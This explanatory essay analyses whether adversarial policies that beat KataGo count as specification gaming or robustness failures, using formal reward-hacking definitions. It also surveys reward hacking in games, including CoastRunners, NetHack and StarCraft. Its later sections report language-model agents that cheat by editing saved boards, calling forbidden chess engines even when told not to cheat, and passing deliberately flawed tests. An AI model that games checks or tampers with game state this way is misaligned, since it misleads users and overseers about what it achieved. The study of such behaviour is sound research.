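# Are adversarial-policy failures specification gaming or robustness failures?

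## Agents trained to win, and opponents trained to beat them

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent by legal play, whether or not it can beat anyone else. The best-known examples come from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. Computers have outplayed the best professionals at Go since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. The attacks described here targeted KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to download, which Wu (2020) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, without copying human games, and its main training signal was which side had won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that loses easily to amateurs but wins nearly every game against KataGo, at KataGo settings where no human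 playing normally would stand a chance.

The result is puzzling because the objective looks correct. The designers wanted wins, and training rewarded wins. AI safety researchers have three diagnoses for a failure like this. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Capability misgeneralization means the objective was correct but the agent stops acting competently when conditions differ from training. Goal misgeneralization means the agent stays competent in the new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. Both kinds of misgeneralization are robustness failures, in which an agent performs poorly on a correct objective when conditions change or an adversary chooses them.

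Designers need to know which kind of failure they have because the fixes differ. If it is specification gaming, they need to change the reward. If the reward was already right, changing it won't help, and the sensible fix is to train the agent against a wider range of opponents and positions. Goal misgeneralization is more worrying than either, because a capable system would be pursuing a goal nobody had asked for.

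### Zero-sum games and the worst possible opponent

Go is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains the other loses. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule that gives each legal move a probability in every position. Write $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average result that player 1 gets when the two players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Every finite game of this kind has a value $v_1^*$, the result under perfect play by both sides. It is the best average result that player 1 can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

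$$v_1^*=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,v_1(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all of player 1's policies and $\sigma$ over all of player 2's. A perfect player 2 can hold player 1 to exactly this number.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this value to measure how badly a policy can go wrong. The best response to $\pi_1$, written $b(\pi_1)$, is the opponent that holds it to its lowest average result. The shortfall is

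$$\delta_1(\pi_1)=v_1^*-v_1(\pi_1,b(\pi_1))$$

and a policy's exploitability is this shortfall, averaged over the two seats at the board. For a perfect policy it is zero. Nobody can compute it for Go, because finding the exact best response means going through the whole tree of possible games, and Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. What a researcher can do is train an opponent and see how much it wins. That gives a lower bound.

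Exploitability is also a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so they suggest asking how hard the winning line is to learn. The same question matters for KataGo. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so everybody could assume that some opponent would beat KataGo. It was surprising that such an opponent took fairly little compute to train and was bad at Go.

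### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. The ko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, so the players cannot keep recapturing the same stone for ever.

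A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into one has no liberties while the other is open. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. Judging which groups are alive is a large part of playing well, and KataGo's worst losses come from misjudging a large ring-shaped group.

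A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two consecutive passes end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty regions that only its stones border. White also gets a few points, called komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, and the half point rules out draws.

When two people have both passed at the end of a Go game, they normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A program needs a rule that works without agreement. KataGo trained most often under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board more or less as it stands. Stones come off automatically only if they lie inside an area that the other side would keep even if it passed on every turn. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that a few hopeless stones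 left in the opponent's territory can therefore prevent that territory from counting for the opponent under computer scoring.

### How a program learns Go from wins and losses

KataGo follows a recipe that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a position $s$ and has two outputs, or heads:

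$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The policy head gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move. The value head gives $v$, an estimate of how the game will end.

The program could play straight from the policy head, and KataGo does so quite well. Normally it first runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and works down the tree, at every step taking the move $c$ that maximizes

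$$V_c+k\,P_c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_c}$$

This is the formula that Wu gives for KataGo, in slightly shorter notation. $V_c$ is the average value of the positions already explored below that move, $P_c$ is the policy head's probability for it, $n_c$ is the number of earlier passes that went through it, and $N$ is the sum of those numbers over all available moves. The constant $k$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search goes more often through moves that have looked good so far, and through moves that have a high policy probability but few earlier passes. When a pass reaches a new position, the program uses the value head's estimate instead of playing the game to the end. After a set number of passes, it chooses its move according to how often the search went through each candidate.

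Visits are the positions a program examines before a move, and more visits make its ordinary play stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move. They combined results from games between different programs and people, which assumes that playing strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. An adversarial policy violates that assumption, but it seems reasonable among ordinary players, and KataGo's margin over humans is large at the thousands of visits used in the main experiments.

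Training data comes from self-play, in which the agent plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules supply the outcome $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\mathbf{q}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The first term pulls the value head toward what actually happened. The second pulls the policy head toward the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. Search usually improves on the policy head's first suggestion, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network in turn makes for a better search. Throughout all this the agent never faces an opponent that did not come out of its own training.

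KataGo differs from AlphaZero in two ways that bear on the claim that it learned from wins alone. First, its network also predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board, because one win or loss per game gives little feedback and these predictions help the network learn which region it misjudged. Second, its search adds a bonus to the ±1 for winning or losing, and the bonus grows with the score. Wu included it to make the program more useful for handicap games and for analysing human play. In the main training run the bonus could never exceed 0.5 in either direction, a limit later lowered to 0.4, so any win still counts for more than any loss. The search could in principle accept a slightly higher risk of losing for a bigger expected margin, so KataGo's objective is very close to winning but not identical to it. It is hard to attribute the defeats to this difference, though,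 because Timbers and colleagues also trained a successful exploiter against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training scores a game only by its result.

### Training an opponent to beat one agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, supplied the basic idea, working with simulated robots that wrestled, took penalty kicks and tried to run past one another. They took an agent that had finished training, which they called the victim, and froze it. Once the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the victim amounts to part of the environment. If $T$ describes how the game moves from one state to the next given both players' actions, the adversary faces

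$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$$

This is a one-player learning problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can solve. The solutions could look absurd. In one game, an adversary meant to block a runner won most of the time without ever standing up.

Wang and colleagues combined this idea with AlphaZero-style training and called the result victim-play. Their adversary was a much smaller network than the strongest KataGo, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and it started from random weights. They had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, so they could not start from a copy of it. They also expected a random start to encourage the search for weaknesses, whereas a copy might have just become a stronger Go player.

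The adversary then played many games against the frozen victim and trained only on the positions where it was the adversary's turn. In self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves because it plays both sides, but here the victim's moves would have taught the adversary to imitate the victim.

The tree search also had to change. Ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the searching program's own network, so an adversary using it would prepare for replies that KataGo never makes. In adversarial tree search, whenever it is the victim's turn in a simulated line of play, the program samples the reply from the policy head of the victim's network. It still chooses the adversary's own moves with roughly the usual formula.

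This faster version ignores the victim's search, so it underestimates a victim that searches ahead. A recursive version runs the victim's whole search at each of those points. Its predictions are much better, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, which makes it impractical against a victim that uses thousands. The main results come from the faster version, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

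A random network loses practically every game against a strong program and learns little from losing. KataGo's extra outputs helped, because the adversary could learn about score and ownership even from games it lost. Training against increasingly strong victims helped more. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move up each time it was winning more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network, it faced that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and for most of this stage it had to win three quarters of its games before moving on. (These victims had a patch against passing too early, because a previous adversary had beaten KataGo by inducing it to do so.) Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million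 games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and do. In Go, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. It can't change the victim's input directly, as the attacker does by altering pixels in the familiar attacks on image classifiers, so it has to play toward a strange position while the victim chooses every other move.

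During training the attacker may also run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but may not look at the weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. Gleave and colleagues had let their attacker see only the victim's actions. In both cases the victim stays fixed. That is realistic for a released program, but it favours the attacker, since a person who kept losing in the same way would presumably try something else.

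A high win rate does not by itself show that the adversary has found a weakness. Somebody could also beat KataGo by training another KataGo for longer, or by letting it search more deeply. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the computing power they used and looked for a circular pattern in the results. They found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by hand. They also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

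The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search in those games still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling its human opponents better would have helped much, since their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo. Even if the adversary had gained several ranks that way, it would still have been a weak amateur.

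## What a correct win condition rules out

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) classifies safety problems by whether the reward was right. It presents a set of small games on a grid, each with two scoring functions. The agent trains on the reward $R$ and never sees the performance function $R^*$, which captures what the designers want. The paper calls a problem one of specification if $R$ and $R^*$ differ, and one of robustness if they are identical.

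"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a boat race among its specification problems. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns just as many points, and both learning algorithms in the paper's experiments ended up doing that. The paper classifies adversaries as a robustness problem, along with changes between training and test conditions.

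Their game for adversaries has three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. An agent that favours one box does badly in the red room, so the agent has to choose at random there.

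Leike and colleagues trained both algorithms on each room separately. A2C, which learns a probability for each action, came close to the best possible result in all three. Rainbow takes the action it rates highest, except for some random moves it makes to explore. In the red room, it learned to keep walking into a wall until a random move sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but had stopped working by the end of training, when only 1% of its moves were random. Both algorithms trained on the same reward, and that reward was exactly right, so the fault was in how Rainbow learned and acted.

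Unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, which faced a frozen opponent, the foe keeps adapting while the agent learns. But the classification depends only on the two scoring functions, and by that test both cases fall in the same category.

### Why gaming needs a gap between two rewards

Write $J_R(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns against opponent $\sigma$. Suppose $R=R^*$ in every position and for every move. Then any single game has the same total under both functions, and so does any average over games:

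$$J_R(\pi,\sigma)=J_{R^*}(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and every }\sigma$$

Specification gaming in the strict sense needs a policy that scores high on $R$ and low on $R^*$. Here the two scores are equal, so no such policy exists. They are also equal in games against the adversary. If KataGo loses nearly every game to it, KataGo averages close to −1 on both the training reward and what its designers wanted.

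Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reach the same place from a formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

This is a contradiction if the two functions are the same or differ only in scale, so scoring a Go game 1 and 0 is as safe as scoring it +1 and −1.

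An inexact reward can be safe too, within limits. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, though it gives some unequal plans the same score. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

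That tolerance disappears once the robot may randomize freely. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. A randomizing policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows, and unless both rewards increase in the same direction, some shift will raise one and lower the other. An almost exact reward therefore lacks the guarantee that an exact one has.

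Their definition is strict, since a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never visit that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. An exact objective is not hackable under this definition either, because the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the true reward.

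Both definitions keep the environment fixed, and a fixed opponent is part of the environment. If the opponent changes, a similar pattern can appear with only one reward:

$$J(\pi,\sigma_{\text{train}})<J(\pi',\sigma_{\text{train}})\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,\sigma_{\text{adv}})>J(\pi',\sigma_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$ against the training opponents and worse against the adversary. This closely resembles Skalse's condition, with two opponents in place of two rewards, which may be why people are tempted to call KataGo's defeats reward hacking. Someone could count the opponents as part of the specification and argue that the designers wanted good results against the worst-case opponent but trained for good results on average. But that is an objection to the choice of training opponents, and +1 for a win is still the right score.

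Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" more broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes cases where an agent wins through a bug in the simulator, even if the reward accurately describes the desired outcome. The argument from $R=R^*$ does not rule out reward hacking in this broader sense.

### Games scored in points

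CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing, is the standard example of a reward that fails the test, and the gridworld boat race is a simplified copy of it. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on those points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward (a reward for intermediate steps) that changed the optimal policy. Going in circles was the best way to earn points, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

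The designers of CoastRunners could have rewarded finishing, but rewarding a win is much harder in the dungeon game NetHack. The player has to go down through some 50 levels full of monsters, fetch an amulet and climb back out. A program can easily detect a win, but learning agents practically never achieve one, so a reward for winning alone would give them nothing to learn from. Küttler and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, therefore suggested the game's own score as a sensible proxy for progress. The score depends partly on how deep the player has gone, how many monsters it has killed and how much gold it has collected. But the researchers warned that expert players can win while keeping the score as low as possible.

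Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report how far apart the two measures can be. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so the score decided the competition. The winner's median was 5,300. A player needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, and human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. The winning program did much better with the easier characters: about one in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000. That is well above the minimum for a winner, yet these characters had typically got no further than about level 10. (Median scores from 2021 say little about current systems. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) shows a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had 25,822 points.)

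Some entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker, and this probably contributed to the large number that starved. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction as intentional, and the top three entries overall were hand-written programs with no neural network. At least some of the gaming was therefore done by programmers who were looking at a leaderboard, so Dharna and colleagues seem only partly right to describe it as agents learning to camp and farm monsters for points. In either case, the gaming was possible because the organisers wanted ascensions but no entry achieved one, so points decided the ranking.

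Researchers still work around this gap. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that an agent could raise its score forever by killing weak monsters on the first level. It rewards exploration instead, because the map is finite and an agent must eventually go down to see more of it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) keeps the score as the training reward but also reports a separate measure of progress, based on how often human players who got equally far went on to win.

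Go does not need such a substitute. When a program plays itself and draws are impossible, one side wins every game, even if both sides play at random. The designers could therefore train from the start on the outcome they cared about.

### Whose reward rises

These examples suggest adding up the reward the agent received in the episodes where it misbehaved. An agent that is gaming its specification collects a lot of reward, as the CoastRunners boat did when it outscored human players.

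In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a case where the reward and the true objective are both easy to measure. A cleaning robot works in a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, while the true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. After training, the robot ended with a sensor reading of 23, one short of the maximum, and had delivered no dirt. An honest policy that Osei wrote by hand got nearly the same reading, averaging 23.9 over 20 layouts, but delivered 3.6 pieces of dirt. Hiding the dirt took fewer steps than delivering it.

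KataGo, by contrast, receives −1, the lowest possible reward, for every game it loses to the adversary, and the adversary receives +1. Someone who saw only KataGo's rewards would conclude that it was playing badly, not that it had found a loophole.

Leike and colleagues conclude from this that ordinary training tends to improve robustness, because a more robust agent usually collects more reward. Training does not correct a faulty reward in this way, and an agent that learns better may just exploit the fault better. For KataGo, training can only correct the weakness if the games it loses enter its training data. The adversary practised against a frozen copy, which could not learn from its losses.

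Checking whether the agent received high reward separates gaming from robustness failures, but it cannot distinguish an agent that has become incompetent from one that is competently pursuing some other goal, because both receive low reward. The check also has to use the reward the agent actually received. KataGo's value head may rate a position as winning until the moment the game is lost, but that estimate is part of the agent, so it cannot count as reward.

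### The adversary's side of the ledger

The adversary's reward rises because it plays moves that would lose to an amateur. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the adversary's makers wanted from it.

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether KataGo had weaknesses, so they rewarded the adversary for beating it. The adversary won, and $R$ matched $R^*$. Suppose a different team had wanted a strong Go player but, to save effort, had trained it only against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their $R$ would count wins over one program, while their $R^*$ would be strength against players in general. The same network would earn nearly the highest possible reward but only a beginner's rank on a public server, which would be as clear a case of specification gaming as the boat in the lagoon.

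Game companies sometimes want an adversary to find exploits. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, a 2026 paper on testing the ice hockey game NHL26, trains an attacking player to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in ways that human players might discover. If the attacker finds a silly shot that goes in nine times out of ten, the testers know what to repair. The reward does not match this goal exactly, because the researchers added smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the goal and for the estimated quality of each shot. In principle, an attacker could collect some of these without finding a real weakness.

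None of this changes the diagnosis of KataGo. The adversary's label depends on what its makers intended, but KataGo gets −1 under either intention.

### Real rewards and learned ones

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used Go to criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method companies were using to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot then trains to score well with the reward model.

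In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo from human preferences. People would choose the better of two Go positions, a reward model would learn to predict their choices from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly. He gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions could be misleading, since a position that looks good need not be winning. Worse, training would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that happened to get a very high score. He reports that chatbots trained this way can likewise end up repeating one word because the reward model scores it highly. He describes winning at Go, by contrast, as "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game".

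Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on real rewards in an open domain at scale. By April 2026, in remarks Willison (2026) quotes, he was pointing to fields with explicit, checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its unit tests.

He is right that the win condition cannot be gamed, in the sense that $R=R^*$ leaves no gap to exploit, but this does not guarantee anything about how the trained program will play. His second reason has a counterpart inside KataGo. The value head is also a learned network that imitates a judgment, and the tree search looks for moves that the value head rates highly, so the search can favor positions that the value head overrates. But the value head learns from real results, and a real result ends each game, so KataGo loses the game if its value head is fooled, whereas a chatbot that fools its reward model still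 gets the reward.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. In over-optimization, the model improves on its training metric, but that metric was never quite what anyone wanted. In overfitting, the metric is the same in training and testing, but the model does well on the training data and badly on new data. KataGo's failure is much closer to overfitting, since the measure is winning in both settings and the games are different. The term is still a loose fit, because Lambert uses it to mean that a model memorizes its training examples, and KataGo beats plenty of opponents it never met in training.

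### What KataGo actually maximizes

All of this assumes that KataGo's objective is exact. That assumption needs checking because Wu added predictions and a score bonus to plain winning and losing.

The score and ownership predictions don't reward the network for large territories or any other result. Training penalizes only wrong predictions, so the network incurs no penalty if it correctly predicts that it will lose the whole board. Wu estimates that these predictions made training about 1.65 times as fast.

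The score bonus does express a preference. With it, the search maximizes

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ is the weight of the bonus. Before each search KataGo sets $x_0$ to the margin that its network currently expects, so the bonus is for doing better than expected. The curve flattens out far from $x_0$, which makes small, likely gains worth pursuing and long shots at a huge margin much less so. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo's extra outputs serve only to speed up training and have no role in actual play. For the predicted score that conflicts with Wu's description, in which the search uses the prediction to compute the bonus. The bonus also finds its way into the network, because the policy head copies the search.

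The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that an objective like this is hackable with respect to winning. For example, suppose that on a 19 by 19 board with $x_0=0$ and $c=0.5$, one style of play wins 90% of games by 1.5 points and another wins 85% by 30.5 points. Both lose the rest by 1.5 points. The average of $u$ is about 0.82 for the first and 0.97 for the second, so the search would favor the style that loses more often.

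A trade of this kind could explain KataGo losing a few games in a hundred, but not almost all of them. Even with the bonus at its limit, a defeat is worth at most −0.5 to KataGo and a victory at least 0.5. Amateurs beat the adversary without much trouble, so the games were winnable. Each time KataGo lost, it got at least one point less than a win would have given it on the objective its search was maximizing.

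## When the rules are right but the environment can be exploited

A computer has to detect a win before it can reward one, and the detection can fail even if the designers know exactly what they mean by winning. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. One agent was credited with success in 40% of its attempts, a rate no earlier method had reached, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold makes the character hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance, and often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle. The software checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so an adjacent monster with that symbol counted as the Oracle.

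In ordinary play, the symbol and the Oracle are always in the same place. The reward was right for every game the designers had in mind and wrong for some games that the software allowed. Write $G$ for the games the designers had in mind, $E$ for all the games the software allows, and $\tau$ for the complete record of one game. Then

$$R(\tau)=R^*(\tau)\ \text{ for every }\tau\in G,\qquad R(\tau)>R^*(\tau)\ \text{ for some }\tau\in E\setminus G$$

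The argument that nobody can game an exact objective holds only if the two rewards are equal on all of $E$. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, so their definition already covers rewards that are equal on only part of $E$. The two rewards are identical for policies that stay inside $G$, so hacking is impossible among those policies, but the rewards can rank policies in opposite orders once the set includes one that eats the mold.

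This kind of gap can occur even in Go, which has short, precise rules. One of the two main attacks on KataGo depends on how a program counts the board at the end of the game.

### Winning through the simulator

Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking caused by a flawed reward from reward hacking caused by an under-constrained environment. With a flawed reward, an agent can score well without doing what the designer intended. In an under-constrained environment, an agent can reach a sensible goal through a bug or an omission. Engineers usually rewrite a flawed reward, and they usually repair an under-constrained environment by fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint. But Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy because the reward and the constraints define the task together.

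Both kinds of fault occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research benchmark in which each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle from the computer game StarCraft II. In one version, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy units could regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and attacked them again instead of killing them. As in CoastRunners, $R$ differs from $R^*$ because the agents could collect points indefinitely without winning.

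In another experiment, the researchers left out these intermediate rewards. The agents' reward rose during training, and they seemed to be learning to fight. According to Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, they had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classified the same behavior as reward hacking if the team had instead penalized the agents for handing over control.

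Comparing $R$ with $R^*$ gives the same diagnosis whichever repair somebody later chose. It would be odd for the diagnosis to depend on that choice. The software recorded a victory, but the researchers wanted agents that could command an army, and the agents had only learned to leave the battlefield. $R$ and $R^*$ therefore differ on those games, although they agree on any battle that the agents fight themselves.

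The comparison is less clear-cut for a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which two teams of simulated agents trained against each other among movable walls, boxes and ramps. The playing area had no limits at first, and the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it up to block the seekers' view. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it, changing both the environment and the reward. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the game.

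The designers wanted the kinds of strategies that a human player might try, so $R$ and $R^*$ differ whenever a bug decides the game. If they had only wanted hiders to stay hidden and seekers to find them, the agents would just be good at hide-and-seek in a world with strange physics. $R$ would then equal $R^*$ even in these games, since a hider who runs away forever does stay hidden.

In an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, the simulator was a neural network trained to imitate the video game Doom. An agent trained inside the imitation found ways of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. It could also make a fireball disappear as it formed, which doesn't happen in the real game. $R$ measured success in the imitation and $R^*$ measured success in Doom, so they differed wherever the network predicted wrongly. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed these errors to situations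 far from the network's training data.

An adversary that beats KataGo does something similar, since the frozen KataGo is part of its environment. The adversary exploits KataGo as the agent exploited the imitation Doom, while KataGo itself exploits nothing in these games.

### Language models and the files behind the game

A Go program can only place a stone or pass, but agents built on language models can often run commands and edit files, including the files that run the game they are playing. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave language models the task of winning at tic-tac-toe. The most common form of cheating was editing the saved board. Some models changed the rules or weakened the opponent, and under a prompt about not losing, models frequently quit rather than risk a losing move. A win on an edited board counts under $R$, the result the program reports, but not under $R^*$,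 which requires winning at tic-tac-toe. However, the opponent used a module called "perfecttictactoe", and if the name was accurate, no model could have beaten it without cheating.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed to look possible. In the board-game tasks, an agent plays chess or Go against another model, starting from a favorable position. A configuration file reveals how to contact a game-playing engine. Finding the file carries no penalty, but trying to use the engine counts as cheating. Of the nine agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use it, GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, and Grok 4.7 tried in all of them. Average cheating rates across ten kinds of task, from mathematics to protein design, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 75% despite never cheating at board games, so good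 behavior in those games did not reliably predict good behavior on the other tasks.

Such tests involve no training, so $R$ here means the result that the task counts as success. It differs from $R^*$ if the user wanted the agent to play unaided. How clearly the user says so matters a great deal. Phan and colleagues repeated an existing chess test and changed one sentence of the instructions. When the sentence described a test of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, as in the original, GPT-6 Astra consulted an engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When it mentioned chess ability "with other players" instead, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance.

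The two versions had the same opponent, engine and definition of a win, and differed only in what the user seemed to want. Phan and colleagues point out that no agent can beat a top chess engine by its own play, so the original wording left it unclear what the agent was supposed to do. If the user would welcome help from an engine, $R^*$ equals $R$, and an agent that calls the engine has simply solved the problem. Some of the 90% therefore probably reflects doubt about $R^*$. But doubt can't explain everything, because when Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their own chess task, Gemini 3.8 Flash still called the engine in 87% of games, though GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never did.

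Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a cause in training. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In a data-entry setting, the model has several written tasks to complete, but the file describing one is empty, and the checking program checks only the answer's format. In two coding settings, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong output. Karpathy had offered unit tests as an example of an explicit, checkable reward. In the coding settings, $R$ is passing the tests and $R^*$ is a correct program, and the researchers deliberately made them differ.

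They compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, with training data that included mathematics and coding problems. In every pair, the later model gamed the settings more often, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from exploiting 10 tasks in 100 to exploiting 27. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites an even steeper rise, from 0.6% to 13.9%, that Thaman measured on a different set of tasks.

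Part of the increase comes from greater competence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on data entry to be able to cheat at it. Models also cheated less at data entry when the instructions let them skip a task they could not do. The rate of invented answers then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented them 7% of the time. The option to give up helped less in the coding settings.

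These results show that being checkable is a weaker guarantee than being exact. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but training models on such checks seems to make them more inclined to pass in ways nobody wanted. In all of these tests, the agent that cheats also gets the good score.

### A pass that loses the game

Wang and colleagues first beat KataGo with an adversary that gets it to pass too early. The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the much larger area that KataGo controls. A human player would regard those stones as dead and the game as over. KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing in reply. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones stop much of the larger area from counting for KataGo, while the adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no KataGo stones.

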